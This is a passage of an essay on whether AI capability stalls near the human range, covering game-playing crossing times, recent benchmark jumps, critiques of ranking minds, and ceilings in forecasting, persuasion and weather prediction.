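| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph whose author gave no source for it, and the StarCraft starting date rests on private conversations with programmers. DeepMind's StarCraft program had beaten a strong professional by 2018, but he was about 13th in that year's standings. In draughts, Chinook only drew its six games with Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew because of illness. But even if the dates were off by ten years, machines would not have crossed the human range in days or months in any of the four games. Chess programs also did not cover most of the distance in one jump. AI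 Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of normal progress, and the notable one, in 2008, was equal to four.

Photographs were the exception. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the test allows five guesses at what each one shows. Five untrained people recruited by AI Impacts had a median error rate of 19 per cent. A neural network reached 15.3 per cent in 2012, and three years later another reached 4.5 per cent, slightly better than the 5.1 per cent of a person who had studied the categories. But hardly anyone practises this task. If thousands of people had trained for it since childhood, as they do for chess, the best of them might have been much better, and machines would have taken longer to pass them.

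The record is evidence against a sudden crossing in tasks like these, but the years it covers include the time researchers spent waiting for faster computers and inventing better methods. Once DeepMind had a good method, AlphaZero took only hours to go from random moves to beating the best chess engine. A reader of Alexander's post suggested that the old chess programs had improved slowly because of how they searched. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further ahead means examining 30 times as many positions, which takes almost five doublings of computing power. At one doubling every 18 months, that is more than seven years for each extra move, although pruning reduces it. A program that improves this way will cross even a narrow range slowly.

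### Good designs with broken parts

Yudkowsky's line shows distances between brain designs, while the prediction depends on how hard each level is to build. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues that the two can differ greatly. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A crawling car may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. But someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour may need two centuries of engineering to catch up with the fast ones. Similarly, the cleverest people may have better copies of the human design rather than a better design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the dead-human level long ago without quickly passing living people.

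Harmful mutations could produce a range this wide. Suppose every child has one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and natural selection removes 1 per cent of such mutations in each generation. The mutations will accumulate until losses balance gains, at an average of 100 per person, and chance will leave most people with between 80 and 120. Because this calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, Grace concludes that we can learn little from the spread of human ability about how quickly engineers could cross it.

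It is uncertain how much of the real spread comes from mutations. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general faults, such as poor insulation of nerve fibres, should make a person worse at everything, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Practice also matters. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts accepts that training and skills other than general intelligence may explain part of such gaps.

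One of Grace's readers asked whether developers might quickly make better copies of an existing AI design. She replied that it would be strange for a field that receives so much effort to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Language models have since given the reader's idea some support. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper about a test of reasoning, reports that language models' scores kept rising after 2017 because of more data and computing power, with no further change of architecture. The early models were held back less by defects than by too little data and computing power.

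### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two pictures

Alexander had believed that machines would cross the human range quickly, and he found Grace's evidence against this very convincing. But he still felt that an average person is far closer to Einstein than to a mouse. He thought that mutations explain why people differ, but not why those differences should be so large compared with the gap between species.

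Alexander wondered whether chess is misleading because brains are not built for it. He compares the brain to an expensive gaming computer whose owner can only run Minecraft on it. If she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, it does only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. Likewise, a bad chess player might be using a tiny part of a powerful brain, and a master a larger part. Driving counts against this idea, because it uses the vision and coordination that brains are built for, yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

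Another possibility was that machines spend little time at a truly human level, and are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander found it suspicious that these strengths and weaknesses should so often average out within the human range. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

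Alexander thought the best explanation was that the human range really is immense. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, he gave a mouse 10 points, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot after twelve and a half, then take more than 37 years to reach Einstein. He had little to base the numbers on. Brain size relative to body size gives about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people, so the step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured as a difference (5 against 2), but smaller when measured as a ratio (threefold against fivefold).

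He also saw a less reassuring possibility, that machines might cross even a very wide range quickly. If evolution raised human intelligence that far above the apes' in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

### What lies above the range

AI Impacts says that its work on the human range does not address how far intelligence could extend above it. Chess and draughts show that the time programs take to cross the human range does not indicate how much room for improvement lies beyond it. In both games, programs took roughly four or five decades to get from beginner to champion. They then went far beyond the best humans in chess, but had almost no room left to improve in draughts.

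A narrow human range is also a poor guide to how much room there is above it. Adults are all about equally good at noughts and crosses because they have reached the task ceiling. Yudkowsky therefore can't conclude that far greater intelligence is possible just because people are much alike. He needs his other argument, that evolution produced a brain that is poorly designed for thinking.

If harmful mutations do explain much of the spread in human intelligence, that would be some evidence that intelligence can rise above the current human range. In the example above, even the luckiest people carry dozens of faults, so nobody alive would show how intelligent a human could be. Alexander mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in theory produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. That assumes the benefits keep adding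 up far beyond the range anyone has observed, and they may well not.

### From under 1 per cent to full marks in eight months

On two newer tests, machines have advanced much faster than the game programs did. ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares, each with at least six levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also new to the game, so blind trial and error scores badly. People can solve all of the games. In March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1 per cent.

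| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize lists the 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the model's figure for the standard setup.

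In September's standard setup, a model carried forward only the notes it saved. The adapted setup also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. This made a large difference to scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rules out software made specially for the test. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

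The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

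These rises look more like Yudkowsky's picture than Grace's, but they are not crossing times in AI Impacts' sense, because neither test records when a machine first matched the weakest person. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that people find easy and current models fail, so its scores start near zero. Once a test is famous, developers can train on similar puzzles, and ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Still, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in unfamiliar games, six months after near-total failure at them, so crossing the human range there did not take decades.

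### Why full marks cannot show superhuman ability

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100 per cent, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). So did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026). The contest cannot rank those nine, because even a system that could solve every open problem in mathematics would have scored no higher.

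An unreliable solver can get full marks on a short test. The Olympiad has six problems, so someone with a 61 per cent chance of solving each one would solve all six about 5 per cent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Among hundreds of strong contestants, a few perfect scores could therefore be partly due to luck.

The other two tests have the same limitation. An agent that scored 100 per cent on the Remote Labor Index would have matched one professional on each project, but might not have surpassed any of them. ARC-AGI-3 caps its total at 100 per cent, so ARC Prize had to count actions to show that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median person, and that still doesn't compare it with the best individual. Unlike an Olympiad medal, a chess rating has no such cap, so it could measure how far engines had gone past Carlsen.

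### Is there a scale at all?

Some critics reject both of Yudkowsky's lines because they doubt that minds can be ranked. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in WIRED, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly holds that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He expects machines to differ from people rather than surpass them, because he thinks a mind that does everything will never match specialised ones.

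Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that there is a single right way to weight goals and environments. Two equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. On their view, a machine may never pass through a roughly humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could miss what was happening.

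A small calculation shows how far the objection reaches. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of minds A and B on task $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that task, which is always positive. The difference between their overall scores is

$$\sum_i w_i \,(a_i - b_i)$$

Suppose a machine scores 95 at algebra and 40 at making sense of a cluttered photograph, while a person scores 60 and 90. If the tasks count equally, the person has the higher average, 75 to 67.5. If algebra counts three times as much, the machine leads by about 81 to 67.5. The critics are right that "human level" depends on an arbitrary choice of weights in a case like this. But a machine that scored higher on both tasks would come out ahead whatever the weights. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires a lead in almost every area, so the concept hardly depends on the weights and still makes sense without a single scale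 of intelligence.

It is unclear whether anyone will build such a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently from machines. Kelly's trade-off between breadth and skill holds when resources are fixed, but a company can put a chess engine, a calculator and a language model into one product and make each one bigger. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the maximum. His own examples provide it for some dimensions of intelligence, since calculators beat people at arithmetic and search engines hold far more text than anyone can remember.

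### Easy questions that models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026), by Google researchers, tests AI models where they are weak. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

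A drop of that size need not mean that anything is badly wrong. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get five answers in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. At the same rate, it would complete 50 steps without a mistake in only about one attempt in five, unless it could notice and correct its errors. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup but only about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's comparison.

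This unevenness is not a ceiling on minds. People answer the exam's questions easily, so minds that can do so already exist. Errors at easy tasks also don't limit what a system can do at hard ones. KataGo, for example, beat professionals despite its blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

An uneven system falls short of superintelligence, and its weakest skill can limit it in any job that needs all its skills. If the same errors persisted through several generations of models while everything else improved, that would be good evidence of a method ceiling, most likely in how current models process images. The freelance projects show no sign of one yet. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21 per cent, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score.

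## Forecasting, persuasion and weather: tasks said to leave little room above humans

Chess engines could go far beyond the best players because chess left plenty of room for improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think few real-world tasks leave as much. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in much of the work people care about, skilled humans already come close to the best possible result. This is a stronger case for performance levelling off near the human level than any claim about brains, because it holds even if machines become far more intelligent than people. They could still do these tasks only slightly better.

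### Computation, knowledge and the task itself

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan describes three limits on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, since people cannot examine enough positions. In writing it is intrinsic to the task, presumably because readers stop agreeing on what would be better once the writing is good enough. In medical research it is knowledge, because nobody knows what a new drug does until someone tests it. Of these three, only chess benefits directly from more computing power, and Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

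Based on this view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. By humans they mainly mean teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no one can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people are already near that limit.

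A task ceiling is a limit intrinsic to the task. A lack of knowledge doesn't qualify, because it holds everyone back only until someone collects the missing facts, and a mind that learned more from the same facts would still have an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that collecting the facts takes time, however good the machine is. Self-driving cars improved much as AlphaZero did, by practising and learning from the results, but they needed over two decades instead of a few hours because nobody could safely put thousands of unreliable self-driving cars on the road. This is one reason they expect AI's effects to take decades. Another is slow adoption. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

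Scott Alexander and several colleagues disputed most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast AI progress. They observe that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The two decades therefore show how much practice those particular programs needed, a method ceiling of sorts, rather than how much driving requires. The comparison leaves out the 16 years a teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, but it does show that a skill doesn't require a fixed amount of experience.

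### A rival who also has the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people who have no tools. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always gained power through technology. They write that modern humans are already superintelligent by that measure compared with their ancestors. So they think AI should be compared with a person who uses AI. They accept that in chess such a person can hardly do better than play whatever the engine recommends. But they think few real tasks depend on speed as chess does. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the overall task.

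This comparison cannot show whether machines can think better than humans, because a person who is free to copy the machine's answer need never do worse than the machine. By this test, no AI could count as superhuman at anything, including chess. The comparison is more useful for finding out whether people still contribute something, which they do if a person with an AI does better than the AI alone.

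### Is the limit where people happen to be?

Alexander and his colleagues agree that some error is irreducible. Like Sotala, they see no reason to think the limit is at the human level, and they doubt that there is a single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

They then apply this to the history of forecasting. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to the best individual forecasters, and in 2020 to teams of those forecasters without special tools. Narayanan and Kapoor now point to teams with tools. Alexander and his colleagues, like Chalmers, think it would be a coincidence if evolution had reached the limit, since excelling at the kind of forecasting tested in contests brought no benefit on the savannah.

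The history shows that the pundits of 1980 were not at a ceiling, but a series of records can also converge on one, as in sprinting, where new records improve on old ones by hundredths of a second. The argument from evolution is better, but it also has a gap, because people did not evolve to play noughts and crosses either, and they play it perfectly because it is easy. A very noisy task could similarly leave little room for improvement if a modest amount of skill captured everything predictable. Alexander and his colleagues concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may be nearer its limit than most fields.

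### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it as the squared difference between the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a government an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year. If it survives, she scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it falls, she scores 0.8², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

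Now suppose that the event really has a probability $q$, and that nobody could know more than that. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero if she forecasts exactly $q$. The second is the irreducible error. If $q$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and one who says 0.6 expects 0.22. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so good forecasters get similar scores on questions like this, and it takes very many questions to tell them apart.

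A score alone cannot locate the ceiling, because we can observe the total but not how it divides between the formula's two terms. The value of $q$ also depends on what information we count as available. A coin in the air has a one-half probability of landing heads for someone watching from across the room, but perhaps not for a machine with a high-speed camera. If a thousand undecided voters will settle an election, the result is less random to someone who has talked to all of them. Some of the uncertainty that looks irreducible to today's forecasters may only come from information they don't have or can't process.

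### What the best human forecasters achieved

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran the largest test of human forecasters, the Good Judgment Project, from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, and each year the project named the top 2 per cent "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

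Teamwork improved forecasts further. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability, by 15 to 30 per cent. Forecasters thus showed within a few years that the markets of 2011 had not reached the limit of what could be known.

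### AI against the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. A forecaster would get about 0.081 by being 91 per cent sure every time and right 91 per cent of the time. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap would close in 15 months.

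The models closed the gap roughly on schedule. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

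Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute itself says its method of extending that comparison to new questions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams, and ForecastBench doesn't test teams.

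The forecasting site Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best AI bots. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero means equal performance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
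| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten Pros individually finished above every bot. Metaculus also combined all 274 bots into a team, which scored −12.1, much as the earlier arithmetic of averaging would suggest for a group that weights weak and strong members equally.

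In September 2026, AI systems placed first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours. As Hindustan Times notes, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about the next four months. Two months later, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to still thought it worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

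The prediction about forecasting has barely held so far. AI has matched trained teams but has not clearly passed them. We should expect this to last for the next ten years if people are at the limit, but only for a season or two if they are not. The change between spring and summer was too small to count as evidence either way.

### Level with the market

Prediction markets and bookmakers are harder to beat than individuals, because anyone who knows better than the current price can profit by betting until it moves. In *The copier line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were shown. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had demonstrably done better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters'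 median came closest.

An AI system can therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by repeating the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters were 100 per cent sure of the cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but the gain was small because a forecast of 92 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.0064, while a forecast of 100 per cent scores zero.

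Results were similar for football. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding and Guo (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of $100. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. All four picked the same result as most likely in 92 per cent of matches, and each lost money when it bet against the market's favourite.

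The market may be strong only because it combines everything today's forecasters know, including the AI systems that now bet in it, and not because it is near the task ceiling. Some traders do beat it. According to Hindustan Times, the company FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June by betting $100,000 where its AI disagreed with the price, and a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These results are weak evidence of skill, because with so many people betting, somebody was bound to get very lucky. Still, if people can beat the market at all, it is not yet at the limit.

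### How much better could forecasts get?

Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found in *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films' box office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that the simple models were already close to the best possible. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) that sport is a special case. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game with a known winner.

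World politics has no such rules. Guessing 50 per cent every time gives an error of 0.25 Brier points. In the sports data, markets reduced this to about 0.21. On Metaculus, where many questions concern politics, the Pros reduced it to about 0.12. A limit estimated from sport would have been far too low for geopolitics, since people had already passed it.

Alexander then guessed how far AI could go. He used a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, and perfect foresight about 100. For each guess, he assumed that AI would improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance had improved on what came before. The table shows the average probability such an AI would give to the true outcome on questions where today's market is at 50 per cent. The last column converts that into a Brier score for a calibrated forecaster, one whose 70 per cent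 forecasts come true 70 per cent of the time. A calibrated forecast of $q$ puts an average probability of $1 - 2q(1-q)$ on the true outcome and has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$.

| AI improves on the best humans by as much as | Score | Average confidence in the truth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| the best forecasting team improved on professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
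| engines improved on chess champions | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The market would score 0.25 on these questions. Even the most optimistic guess is that only about a quarter of the error could be removed, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that a gap like the one in chess is impossible here. The figures are very rough, and Alexander calls some of them napkin maths. Forecasting also need not have as much room above humans as chess does. Alexander gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the top humans.

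Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, gives a more practical reason to expect further gains. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. These systems still fail to open some web pages that any person can read, and sometimes misapply probability. They already match the best human forecasters, and with such obvious faults they are unlikely to have reached the limit of forecasting skill.

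### Debate champions against chatbots

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human persuader or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

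The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm, and a typical one had already held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

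| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Go professionals improved after studying superhuman play, but the debaters' gain of about one point could have been due to chance. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average.

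The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### Where the lead comes from

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This version made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the shift in opinion, and their accuracy mattered less.

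This is superhuman performance, but it comes from speed. Message for message, the AI argued no better than a coached champion. Chalmers would not count speed as greater intelligence, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the AI has insight into people that experts lack. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting, so nobody could send prepared answers. A team of debaters with a library of ready-made arguments might do much better than one debater typing, and is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

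Their exact prediction also remains open because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, and people give up little or nothing by supporting a different policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Nobody has tested whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings, and such a test would be unethical. But the broader claim, that persuasion leaves hardly any room above trained people, looks wrong for text conversations, where the AI moved opinion about 50% more than the debaters did.

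### Better than people, but not irresistible

In the same experiments, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI was clearly more persuasive, but just over half of the opponents it talked to still did not support the policy. This counts against the assumption, sometimes made in discussions of superintelligence, that a good enough persuader could talk anyone into anything.

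Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

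These experiments cannot rule out that a more intelligent system could find arguments that convince more people or persuade them for longer. But the audience sets much of the task ceiling in persuasion, because people can stop reading, distrust the source or forget, and they also hear from the other side.

### Why weather forecasts run out

For weather, unlike politics, physicists have a theory of where the limit lies. Forecasters start a computer model from the measured state of the atmosphere, and small errors in that starting state grow. If the error doubles every two days, then after $t$ days an initial error $e_0$ has become

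$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/2}$$

Suppose a forecast's temperatures start a quarter of a degree wrong, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches eight degrees. The forecast then lasts ten days. Cutting the initial error to a quarter extends it to 14 days, and doing so again extends it to 18. Each extra four days requires measurements four times as precise, but on this account there is no final limit, and with good enough instruments we could forecast next year's weather.

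Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered that weather is chaotic, argued in his 1969 paper *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict than this. He noted that small features change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can form within an hour, while a storm system a thousand kilometres wide develops over days. Errors in the forecast of small features soon spread to features twice as large, and then to features twice as large again. Better instruments remove only the earliest steps in this spread, which take the least time.

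In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If the final step, up to the largest weather systems, takes a time $T$, the whole chain takes

$$T + 0.63\,T + 0.40\,T + \dots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,T$$

There are infinitely many steps, but their total duration is finite. If $T$ were five days, the chain would last 13.5 days however small the first error was. Lorenz estimated that forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns. His argument depends on small-scale motions carrying enough energy. If they carried much less, the steps would not shrink in this way and the limit on forecasting could disappear.

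Day-to-day weather forecasting has a real limit, which meteorologists usually put at about two weeks, but forecasts still have moderate room to improve before they reach it. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that the range of useful forecasts had been growing by about one day per decade. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that measuring the atmosphere's starting state ten times as accurately would extend that range by up to five days.

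### Have AI models broken the two-week limit?

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics step by step. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used one such model, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to question the two-week figure. They slightly adjusted each forecast's starting state until GraphCast's output matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

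Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because choosing the starting state required knowing what the weather would be. The experiment shows that GraphCast can forecast the weather correctly a month ahead from some starting state close to the measured one. The adjustments might have corrected measurement errors or compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim tried the same adjusted starting states in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, at four days into the forecast. Some of the improvement therefore came from correcting measurement errors, but much of it was probably specific to GraphCast.

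AI models may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's argument. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that physical models show. A model without that growth would make the atmosphere seem predictable for longer than it is. The two-week limit is less certain than it was before 2025, but it hasn't been disproved.

### Hurricanes and the official forecast

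Hurricane forecasts allow a comparison between machines and experts who use tools. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center compare the output of many computer models and issue an official five-day forecast. Since June 2025, those models have included an AI model from Google DeepMind. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the official forecasts did.

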